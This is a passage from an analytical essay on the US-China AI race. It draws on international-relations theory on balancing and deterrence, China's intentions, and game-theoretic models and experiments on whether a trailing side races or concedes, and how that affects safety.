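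The size of the lead affects how convincing a signal is. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Washington is benign, and Washington then lets foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. If 80 per cent of benign leaders would do this and only 20 per cent of greedy ones, Beijing's estimate should rise to 2/3. If a larger lead means that 40 per cent of greedy leaders would do it, the estimate rises only to 1/2. If the lead has also raised the threshold to 4/5, Washington needs a step that 80 per cent of benign leaders would take but no more than 10 per cent of greedy ones.

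Slowing down is a weaker signal when the leader is far ahead. A three-month pause is risky for a leader with a six-month advantage, but one with a two-year advantage loses little by it, so a greedy leader could pause too. The longer pause that Amodei hopes a big lead would allow might still make AI safer, but Beijing would learn less from it about American intentions.

A leader could do more by making its rival less vulnerable. Jervis notes that around 1960 some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles better, because a Soviet leadership that did not fear a surprise attack would be easier to live with. In AI, the United States could share fixes for flaws in software that Chinese hospitals and banks use, or accept verified limits on AI directed at nuclear forces. If such steps raised China's payoff from 0 to 1 when it holds back and the leader races, the threshold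 in the game would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. But the United States would lose some of its ability to threaten China.

Jervis also recommends inspection and splitting a large bargain into many small exchanges, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Inspecting AI is harder than counting ships, but the two governments could start with something visible, such as the number of chips in a declared data centre. Speeches and essays are the weakest signals, because a greedy leader can produce them as easily as a benign one. Export controls cannot reassure Beijing either, since a United States seeking domination would impose them at least as readily as one seeking only security.

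### Which kind of rival China is

In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argue that China is a security seeker. They studied 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and concluded that Beijing's aims are limited and long-standing. They think it cares most about the survival of its regime, its borders and the territories it claims, and has little wish to replace the United States. China's nuclear history fits this view, because China kept a small arsenal for decades after its first test in 1964 and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also has reasons to be afraid, because the United States bases forces in Japan and South Korea and restricts China's access to chips it needs.

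An ambitious government would also deny wanting to replace its rival, which weakens this case. China's territorial claims have been consistent for many decades, and that is better evidence than its statements about the United States. But a limited aim can still require war, as China's claim to Taiwan could.

In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi argues from Communist Party texts that Beijing has worked since the end of the Cold War to displace American power, first in Asia and later worldwide, and that its aims expanded whenever it judged the United States to be weakening. China's conduct in the South China Sea supports his argument. Xi said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building there, but China later put missiles on them. It also rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims. In 2017, five years before the main American chip controls,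 Beijing announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Wanting to lead in a technology is weak evidence of greed, since the United States wants the same thing. Party texts are also often vague enough to support several readings. Still, if Doshi is right about the timing, China was more cautious when the gap in power looked larger, as the deterrence model predicts. But a security seeker could have behaved similarly, because a richer state can afford to push its defences further out.

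Some of the best-known evidence fits both accounts. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. The increase alone doesn't show whether Beijing feared that American missile defences and accurate weapons could defeat a small force, or wanted protection from American nuclear threats while it attacked Taiwan.

More useful evidence would come from how China behaves when its situation changes:

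- If the United States credibly reduced a threat, a security seeker would spend less on countering it, while a greedy state would use the opportunity to press its claims.
- A security seeker's efforts should rise when American threats rise. A greedy state should push hardest when the United States is distracted or weak.
- Accepting inspection would be convincing if China did it when it had something to gain by cheating. Cooperation on minor matters would prove little, since the greedy players in the experiment also cooperated when the stakes were low.
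- Private records of how leaders explained their decisions would be better than public speeches, as Soviet archives were for the Cold War, but historians may wait decades for them.

How China sees its own claims matters too. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, some states sincerely believe their illegitimate demands are legitimate, and with such states standing firm is riskier than usual and conciliation is safer. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it may see American help for the island as aggression even if Washington sees it as defence.

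The evidence best fits Glaser's hardest case, a state with ambitions in its own region and real fears about its regime and its nuclear deterrent. With such a rival, how an AI lead is used matters more than how long it lasts. AI that helped Taiwan detect and stop an invasion fleet would check China's ambitions while adding little to its fear of an attack on the mainland. AI that could find Chinese missile submarines would frighten Beijing badly, even if Washington never meant to use it.

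## 1979–2010: Whether weaker states oppose the strongest state or join it

The deterrence and spiral models describe two states facing each other. When there are more than two, the weaker ones can also combine against the strongest or join it. Since 1979 political scientists have argued about which is more common, using cases as old as ancient Assyria.

### Balancing against power or against threat

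Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the standard answer in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that each state has to look after its own survival because no world government protects states from one another, and that a state that joins the strongest side helps create a power that could later dominate it. He therefore expected weaker states to build up their own strength and, when they had a choice, to join the weaker side. Applied to AI, his theory predicts that other states will oppose a commanding American lead even if Washington behaves well, because the lead itself alarms them.

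Waltz left unclear whether he was predicting how states behave or how their rivalries turn out. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), imagines one state arming against a rising power while three others do nothing. Most of these states do not oppose the rising power, but the one that arms can still restore the balance of power if it does enough. In AI, China is the only state close behind the United States, and it could undo an American lead without allies.

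Stephen Walt thought Waltz had misidentified what states fear. By the 1980s the United States and its allies were much richer and stronger than the Soviet bloc, so states that balanced against power alone should have sided with Moscow, but Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States. Walt concluded that states balance against threat, which depends on a state's total power, how close it is, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions look. The same factors can be applied to a large American lead in AI.

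| Component of threat | The Soviet Union, seen from Western Europe | An American AI lead, seen from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | Smaller than America's | Greater, if AI adds to American wealth and military strength |
| Nearness | Its army stood in the middle of Germany | An ocean away, but with bases in Japan and South Korea, and distance does not limit cyberattacks |
| Offensive capability | Large tank forces suited to invasion | Depends mainly on whether AI can disable networks or find missile submarines |
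| Perceived intentions | Hostile, especially after the Berlin blockade | Worse after talk of lasting dominance and limits on chips |

Under Walt's theory, a leader has more control over how others react, because they respond to its conduct as well as its strength. But he did not think good behaviour would be enough to make states side with the strongest power. In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (Walt, 1985), he warned that a state allied with a dominant power has to trust that power to remain benevolent. He argued that the state is safer with partners too weak to dominate it, and that they will value its help more.

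### Walt's Middle East study

*The Origins of Alliances* (Walt, 1987) tests these ideas on the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. Walt identified 36 alliances, involving 86 decisions by governments to join, and examined whether each decision was an attempt to balance against a threat or a way of giving in to it. He also considered shared ideology, foreign aid, and penetration (one state's manipulation of another's politics from within) as other explanations.

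Walt's account begins with *From the Baghdad Pact to the Six Day War*, a chapter on the years up to 1967. In 1955 Iraq joined a British-backed alliance, the Baghdad Pact, and Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia drew together against it. Walt found that such balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, which was mostly limited to weak and isolated states. He also found that aid by itself had little influence on which side a government chose.

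The numbers depend on Walt's judgement about which threat each government feared most. A government with enemies on both sides may appear to be balancing no matter which side it joins. *Unity in Action* avoided some of this problem by using records of how Middle Eastern states treated one another, for 1948–78 and 1966–93, to group states statistically by similar behaviour. It concluded that Arab alignments against Israel owed more to ideology than Walt had allowed.

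Walt's study is also limited to states that faced a serious external threat. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) compares such states to people in a burning house, who all run for the exits whatever they would otherwise prefer. Walt's evidence shows how threatened states react, but not how often states that feel safe join the stronger side. China may feel threatened by an American AI lead, but many other countries may not.

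### States that hid, and states that joined for gain

The historian Paul Schroeder challenged Waltz in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), which draws on three centuries of European politics. He found that most states usually tried to avoid balancing. Some hid, by declaring neutrality or hoping that someone else would deal with the danger. Some tried to settle the underlying dispute through agreed rules. Others joined the stronger side, which Schroeder thought was more common than balancing, especially among small states. States usually balanced only after these other methods had failed. Schroeder based his claims about frequency on his reading of the history and gave no count of cases.

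In *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995), Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman defended realism, Waltz's school, against Schroeder. They suggested that evidence against balancing might support power transition theory, another kind of realism. In that theory, a dominant state keeps the peace until a rival has nearly caught up, so a large lead is safer than a shrinking one. Fiammenghi objects that this makes realism impossible to disprove, because some version of it fits whether states balance against the strongest state or submit to it.

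Schweller argued that fear is only one reason to join the stronger side. States balance to protect what they have, but they often bandwagon to get something they want. He therefore expected satisfied states to support the existing order even when its defenders are stronger, and dissatisfied states to join a rising power that promises to overturn it. So rewards attract followers better than threats, since a state forced into an alliance will leave it at the first chance.

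Louis XIV of France used rewards with great success between 1667 and 1679. England, Sweden and the Dutch Republic had formed a Triple Alliance against him. In 1670 he promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory for joining an attack on the Dutch, and Sweden changed sides in 1672. Subsidies won over several German princes, and the Austrian emperor agreed to stay neutral. By 1679 Louis could dictate the peace. But he kept expanding, and ten years later most of these states were fighting him in a new coalition.

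Napoleon attracted followers in the same way and then turned them against him. He enlarged the middle-sized German states at the expense of their tiny neighbours, and in 1807, after defeating Russia, he offered the Tsar new territory in return for an alliance. Prussia's foreign minister wanted Prussia to join the alliance, but Napoleon refused and took a third of Prussia's land. In 1813 Prussia and Austria joined Russia and Britain against him, and by February 1814 their armies were twice the size of his. Schweller argues that this coalition would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his allies and neutral states.

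Schweller picked these cases to show that bandwagoning for profit happens, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. Many of the states he describes were also helping an aggressor divide up its victims, and the United States is unlikely to offer other countries a share of Chinese territory. It can offer access to advanced chips and models, but the history of Louis and Napoleon suggests that such offers would work only while the countries that accept them feel better off than those that refuse.

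### The missing coalition after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States became the only superpower, which scholars call unipolarity. Waltz and Christopher Layne both predicted in 1993 that it would not last. Waltz expected Germany and Japan to become great powers again, and Layne thought new great powers would end American dominance between 2000 and 2010.

After the Cold War, Germany and Japan kept their alliances with the United States. NATO grew from 16 members to 28 by 2009, taking in former Soviet allies and three former Soviet republics. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the United States accounted for 45 per cent of the world's military spending in 2007, and the next four countries for four or five per cent each. Yet no group of major powers formed an alliance against the United States.

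Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) gives the argument for a commanding lead its best theoretical support. He argued that states balance against a stronger state only when they have some chance of success. Once the strongest state is far enough ahead in economic, military and technological power, balancing is futile, and weaker states do better to accommodate it. Geography also helped the United States. Its possible rivals are all in or near Europe and Asia, so any that grew strong would alarm its neighbours long before it could challenge Washington. Wohlforth expected American dominance to be peaceful and lasting, and saw American withdrawal from the world as the main danger to it.

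Fiammenghi described the relationship between a state's power and its security as a curve. At first, more power makes a state safer, because it attracts allies and deters enemies. After a certain point, more power makes it less safe, because allies leave and opponents arm. If its power keeps growing, eventually no coalition could defeat it, and its opponents have to join it. A state trying to build a commanding lead would therefore be in the most danger just before the lead became commanding.

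Neither Wohlforth nor Fiammenghi says how large a lead has to be to pass the threshold. Observers can tell that the leader has passed it only when others stop resisting, so the threshold can't explain why they stopped. Fiammenghi also assumes that the leader's share of power keeps rising, so he has to treat rivals' efforts to build up their own strength as relatively ineffective. For AI, that means discounting the main response to expect, since China's best chance of closing the gap is through its own companies and laboratories.

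Walt's theory can explain the same events without a threshold. The United States was far from most other major powers, it had not tried to conquer them, and many of them wanted its protection. If Walt is right, a less restrained America would have met more opposition even with the same lead. A third explanation is that Russia and China could already deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, so they needed allies less.

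### Five centuries of coalitions

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) examined balancing over the last five centuries. In Europe, states often formed coalitions against the strongest power. An earlier study by Jack Levy and William Thompson had found that they did so most reliably when that power held a third or more of the great powers' military strength. Such coalitions were much rarer against the leading sea power. Greater concentration of power at sea led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, and states allied with it more often than against it.

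Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to the threat each kind of power poses. A strong land power can take its neighbours' territory, while a sea power mainly wants access to markets and has too small an army to occupy other great powers. This finding seriously challenges the threshold claim, because if sheer size made balancing futile, Europe's dominant land powers should have met less resistance as they grew, but they met more. The United States may have escaped a coalition after 1991 because it was a sea power. But few states have ever led the world at sea, so the pattern rests on a small number of cases.

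An AI lead could resemble either kind of power. A country that sells AI services abroad gains from trade, as Britain did in the nineteenth century, and its customers may prefer its dominance to their neighbours'. If the country used the same lead against a rival's networks or nuclear forces, it would threaten the rival at home, as a large army on the border would.

### Older systems of states

Europe may also be a poor guide to the rest of history. *Testing Balance of Power in World History* (Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues, 2007) examines whether balancing occurred in eight international systems, most of them ancient or outside Europe, that together cover more than two thousand years. The table shows what happened in six cases, which also appear in a book edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth.

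| System | How weaker states responded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and its neighbours, c. 900–600 BCE | A coalition of kings fought Assyria at Qarqar in 853 BCE, but later resistance was mostly piecemeal | Assyria dominated the region until Babylonians and Medes destroyed its capital in 612 BCE |
| Greek cities and Persia, fifth century BCE | About 30 cities resisted the invasion of 480 BCE, while many submitted or stayed out | Persia failed to conquer Greece |
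| Rome and the eastern Mediterranean, from c. 201 BCE | Smaller states asked Rome for help against the kings near them | Rome came to dominate the region |
| India, c. 600–232 BCE | The kingdom of Magadha defeated its rivals one by one | Its rulers built an empire over most of the subcontinent |
| China, up to 221 BCE | Alliances against the kingdom of Qin kept breaking up, partly because Qin bribed and threatened their members | Qin conquered all its rivals |
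| East Asia, 1300–1900 | Korea and Vietnam usually accepted a lower ceremonial rank than China | China held first place for long periods, though Japan invaded Korea in 1592 |

Wohlforth and his colleagues concluded that their results contradict any theory that predicts systems of states will tend towards balance. Weaker states often waited for others to act, or feared a neighbour more than the distant leader. Whether one state came to dominate depended more on its ability to govern what it had conquered, and on whether new powers entered from outside the system, than on whether weaker states opposed it.

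These cases support the concession prediction, because weaker states repeatedly failed to unite against a dominant power. They also show why a trailing state might refuse to concede. Qin's rivals lost their independence because they did not stay united, while Korea kept its own kings and laws under Chinese dominance. A state deciding whether to accept second place must guess which outcome it faces. China's nuclear deterrent protects it from losing its independence as Qin's rivals did.

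### How declining powers behave

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of the largest economies and stayed down for at least five years. The declining state retrenched in 11 to 15 of these cases (61 to 83 per cent), meaning it cut its commitments or spending, or relied more on allies. Six of the 15 later recovered their rank. Declining states seldom started preventive wars.

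The range of 11 to 15 reflects four cases that were hard to classify, but even 11 is a majority. British concessions in the Americas and the Soviet retreat under Gorbachev fit the pattern. China does not, because it has been climbing the ranking and overtook Japan as the second-largest economy in 2010. MacDonald and Parent's evidence suggests how China might act if it became convinced that it was in lasting decline. An American lead in one technology would not convince it of that while the rest of the Chinese economy kept growing.

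### Soft balancing

Some scholars explained the lack of a coalition against the United States by arguing that states were balancing in quieter ways. In separate 2005 articles, Robert Pape and T. V. Paul described soft balancing, in which states use diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to obstruct a stronger state without challenging it militarily. Pape expected such measures to lead to military balancing if the United States continued to act aggressively on its own. Paul thought states choose soft balancing when the strongest state's conduct worries them but does not threaten their sovereignty.

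Their main example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. France, Germany and Russia opposed it at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil. The United States lost legitimacy and a northern front as a result, but it still invaded.

Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005) that nobody could tell soft balancing from ordinary diplomatic disagreement. European governments had not raised their military spending or formed new alliances, as states that feared the United States would have done. Lieber and Alexander thought this was because American policy after the September 2001 attacks threatened only terrorists and a few hostile governments. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued in another article that year that the supposed cases of soft balancing had other motives. Russia built a nuclear reactor in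 Iran, for example, largely because its nuclear industry needed the money.

In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne defended his view that states were resisting. He pointed out that the absence of a new balance of power does not prove that nobody tried to create one. He also described what he called leash-slipping, in which a state builds up its own capabilities so that it can act without the leader's permission, even if it does not expect the leader to attack it. For example, the European Union decided to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the American military controlled GPS. China built another, BeiDou, and completed it in 2020.

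Lieber and Alexander had the stronger argument about Iraq, since the governments that opposed the war lost little by doing so and soon repaired their relations with Washington. Layne's point about avoiding dependence has held up better. Building a second navigation system costs billions and makes sense only for a state that does not want to depend on the first, whether or not that state is hostile to the country that owns it. A country that builds its own AI chips and models may have the same motive.

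### Unprotected states and the bomb

The governments that Washington did threaten behaved differently. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011–12) challenged Wohlforth's claim that unipolarity is peaceful. Monteiro calculated that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. He argued that weaker states that resist American demands cannot match American forces and have no rival superpower to protect them. Nuclear weapons therefore become their best hope of safety, but trying to get them can itself bring an attack.

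Libya and North Korea made opposite choices. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, a few months after American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein in Iraq. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the same year and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea treated his fall as a reason to keep its bombs. Overwhelming American strength may have helped win Libya's concession, but America's part in the 2011 intervention made it harder to get another.

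In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro expects less opposition from major powers that already have nuclear weapons, provided the United States accommodates their economic growth. He argues that the United States can keep its military dominance only if it does this for its main competitors, above all China. A nuclear-armed state has little reason to mount a military challenge while its economy can grow, but it gains a reason if the leading state tries to contain that growth. By this reasoning, the American chip controls would cause balancing if Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold back its whole economy.

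### Russia and China since 2008

Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, four months after NATO promised that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and attacked the whole country in 2022. Russia was much weaker than the United States, but it used force against neighbours that were moving towards the American side and that the United States had no treaty obligation to defend.

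Russia has also found partners. Weeks before the 2022 invasion, Russia and China declared a friendship with "no limits" and jointly opposed NATO's enlargement. Iran supplied drones for the war, and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024 and sent soldiers. But China has not promised to fight for Russia, and its companies gained from the war by buying cheap Russian oil. This cooperation is closer to balancing than anything in the 1990s, though it is much looser than the coalitions against Louis XIV or Napoleon.

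China increased its military spending every year for three decades, according to SIPRI. In 2024 it spent an estimated $314 billion, compared with $997 billion for the United States. Its spending stayed near or below two per cent of output, so its forces grew mainly because its economy did. At market exchange rates, the Chinese economy grew from about a ninth the size of the American one in 1999 to nearly two-thirds in 2024. This looks more like steady growth by a state that could wait than a sudden reaction to American dominance.

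Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argue that the threshold still holds. They place the United States safely above China and far above everyone else, and argue that balancing remains largely absent. A reply published by the Cato Institute argues that unipolarity is over and that a state can shape world politics while being much weaker than the leader, as Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union did.

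The two sides disagree partly about what to call a great power. Brooks and Wohlforth are right that no coalition has tried to match American power worldwide. But China did not need a coalition to narrow the gap, and Russia did not need to match the United States to attack Ukraine. The threshold claim has held up as an explanation of why states avoid openly competing for world leadership, but it has done badly as a prediction that rivals will accept the leader's terms.

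In 1999 the United States led in nearly every kind of power, and China still built the means to compete. A lead of a year or two in AI would be much narrower, unless AI quickly gave its owner a similar advantage in everything else. Chinese leaders who doubt that AI will do this have little reason to think competing is futile.

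## 1983–2026: What models of races predict for the side that is behind

Scholars who claim that weaker states give up once the leader is far enough ahead have never said how far that is. Economists have modeled a similar problem, firms racing for a patent, and since 2013 researchers have built models of the same kind for AI. Modelers specify what each side can do and how much it values each outcome, so a reader can see what makes the trailing side quit. The results are proven only under those assumptions.

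### Patent races

Suppose two firms race for a patent worth £100 million. The research takes ten stages, and each firm can finish one stage a month for £3 million. If one firm starts a month early and both work at that speed, the early firm will finish first. The other firm would spend £27 million on nine stages and win nothing, so it does better to stay out. The leader then has no rival and can work more slowly.

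In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions even a tiny head start can keep rivals out in this way. The result depends on whether the trailing firm can leapfrog, meaning become the firm with the shorter expected time to the discovery. Luck makes that possible. If each stage may take a week or a year, the late starter might have a 40 per cent chance of winning. That chance is worth £40 million, which is more than the costs of about £30 million, so the firm will compete. With a 20 per cent chance, worth £20 million, it will stay out.

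In a 1985 model without luck, the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that the trailing firm gives up once the leader is far enough ahead. In their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), progress depends partly on luck. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro reached the same conclusion for a race with two stages in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987).

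These models support the prediction that rivals concede when the lead is large, and Anthropic's view that close races are the most intense. They also suggest that the American lead of 2026 was too small to discourage China. A laboratory half a year behind can still overtake the leader, because research is uncertain and the laboratory can learn from the leader's work.

### The discouragement effect

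The discouragement effect is economists' term for a weaker competitor's tendency to try less. A common model treats a contest as a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effective effort. The table applies this model to a prize worth 100 to both sides, when the trailing side gets less effective effort from each unit it spends.

| Effect of the trailing side's spending, compared with the leader's | Each side spends | Trailing side's chance of winning |
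|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 | 50% |
| Half | 22 | 33% |
| A quarter | 16 | 20% |
| A tenth | 8 | 9% |

Both sides spend less as the gap grows, but their spending falls slowly. A trailing side that gets half as much for its money still spends nearly as much as it would in an even race.

A 2015 survey of contest experiments by Emmanuel Dechenaux, Dan Kovenock and Roman Sheremeta found that weaker players generally put in less effort than stronger ones, as the theory predicts. It also found that participants often spend more than the theory predicts, perhaps because people enjoy winning. A government that values first place for its prestige may be hard to discourage for the same reason.

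A weaker competitor may also gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews other experiments in which participants took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. In AI, gambling could mean skipping safety tests, so a discouraged rival could spend less and still be more dangerous.

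### Safety and the gap between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety in a race between teams to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

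A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, the team considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the second team can overtake the leader only by cutting its safety to just under *s* − *g*, where *s* is the leader's safety level and *g* is the gap between the top two teams. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *g* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore the better choice when *s* is greater than *g*/*e*, so the leader can't raise its safety above *g*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

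| Gap | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

This model is the clearest mathematical case for a safety margin, because the leader's precautions grow in proportion to its lead. They also shrink in proportion to enmity, so a policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves the precautions unchanged. Chip controls could have that effect if they hold China back but also convince Beijing that an American victory would be a disaster.

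The second team never wins in this version of the model, but the possibility that it will take a risk still limits how cautious the leader can be. The second team loses nothing by competing, so it has no reason to drop out. The model can therefore show how much safety a lead allows, but not whether a large lead makes a rival concede.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if every team knows everyone's. With five teams, these figures rise to 80 and 83 per cent.

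### Roussel's model of a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint, ask when two states would choose to pause the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work. Each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a level of 0.85. Racing therefore carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Four variables determine what the states do:

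- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, compared with 1 for winning safely itself.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, falls on both states and can exceed the value of winning.
- Uncertainty determines how reliably the state with greater capability wins.

If both states make the same choice, the laggard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(gap/uncertainty)). If only the laggard races, giving up safety reduces the effective gap by 0.15.

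With an uncertainty of 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the laggard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 11.9 per cent, if both states pause. If only the laggard races, the effective gap falls to 0.05 and its chance rises to 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or 37.8 per cent. At a gap of 0.5, the laggard's chance is 0.67 per cent if both pause and 2.9 per cent if it races alone. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the same four figures.

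Roussel and colleagues find four patterns of stable outcomes, in which neither state would gain if it alone changed its choice. In Safe Harmony both states pause. In Preemption both race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, so the result depends on what each state expects of the other, as in Kydd's trust game. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table shows the values of *C* that produce each pattern when the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is 0.1.

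| Gap | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| 0.5 | Never | Below 4.1 | Never | Above 4.1 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause. At a gap of 0.5 it pauses however little it fears losing control, because it will almost certainly win anyway. But the laggard must fear a catastrophe more before it will join the pause, so the leader's safety margin does not make the laggard concede.

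The laggard has much less reason to race at the larger gap, however. If *C* is 2, each win by racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2, or 0.55. At a gap of 0.2, racing is worth 0.378 × 0.55, or 0.208, and pausing is worth 0.119. At a gap of 0.5, racing is worth 0.016 and pausing 0.007. The laggard still races, but it gains only about 1 per cent of the value of a safe win by racing rather than pausing.

The model leaves out the cost of racing. If racing cost the laggard 2 per cent of the value of a safe win, it would give up at the larger gap but keep racing at the smaller one. The same discouragement effect makes Subversion unlikely at very large gaps unless the laggard has another reason to race.

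Subversion is also less dangerous than a race between both states, though the leader accepts a higher chance of losing. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard wins 37.8 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in 15 per cent of those cases, so the total risk of catastrophe is 5.7 per cent. At a gap of 0.5, the total risk is 0.4 per cent. If both states race, the risk is 15 per cent.

The model probably makes pausing look easier than it is. A leader that pauses at a gap of 0.2 still wins 62 per cent of the time against a laggard that races, so its "pause" is more like a slow, careful programme than a halt. A leader that stopped completely would lose its lead if the pause lasted long enough. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision, whereas real governments could watch each other and change course.

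The uncertainty variable in their formulas measures luck, because one of the two states always wins. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. At an uncertainty of 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27 to 44 per cent, a smaller proportional gain than before. The laggard then joins the pause once *C* exceeds about 1.6, down from 3.6. More luck therefore makes a pause easier to reach in this model, although in a patent race it keeps the follower competing.

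Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has grown enough to make a mutual pause more plausible. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI summit in Britain. China signed it too, but a state gives up little by signing a joint declaration. Safe Harmony holds only if both states fear catastrophe, and this evidence shows much more about American opinion than about the views of Chinese leaders.

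### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize.

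Unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of a setback that would wipe out its earnings, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and excluded people who failed a comprehension test, found no partner or dropped out.

The results did not support the original hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The main findings come from exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence because researchers who look for patterns after seeing the data can find some by chance.

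The strongest pattern was imitation. A participant whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next. The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26 per cent lower for each step they were ahead. That result was barely significant in one full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

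The players could not give up, cooperate by agreement or attack each other, and competing cost them nothing. The experiment can therefore show how a trailing side races, but not whether it would concede. It suggests that a leader that visibly cuts corners encourages its rival to do the same.

### A leader that lets its rival catch up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than AI can at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

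In the outcome called pacing, the follower always races while it is behind. The risk of disaster depends only on the leader's AI, so the follower can increase its profits without adding to the danger until it catches up. The leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up, or it may advance at the same rate as safety research. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at the safe rate. The follower neither concedes nor turns hostile, and the leader gives up its lead for the sake of safety.

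Whether this happens depends on the risk of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh measure as a rate of disaster over time. Suppose that a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, pacing cannot last, because the extra growth from racing is worth the risk. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Above 1, racing is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing even if its rival kept racing.

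In the middle range, a leader deciding whether to slow down has to know how its rival will respond. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, at a rate of 0.9, of a small leader facing a rival that will race whatever happens. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader, and waiting for the rival to catch up before racing again is worth 0.340. A leader that expected the rival to slow down after catching up would wait.

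Stronger rivalry widens this middle range. If a rival's progress hurt a firm at a rate of 1.9 instead of 1, almost as much as the firm's own progress helped it, pacing would become possible at a risk of only 0.05, but racing would remain stable up to a risk of 1. Two states that care mostly about their relative power may therefore be able to keep pacing at levels of danger where less hostile firms could not, but racing breaks down at the same level for both. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, although they designed the model for profit-seeking firms.

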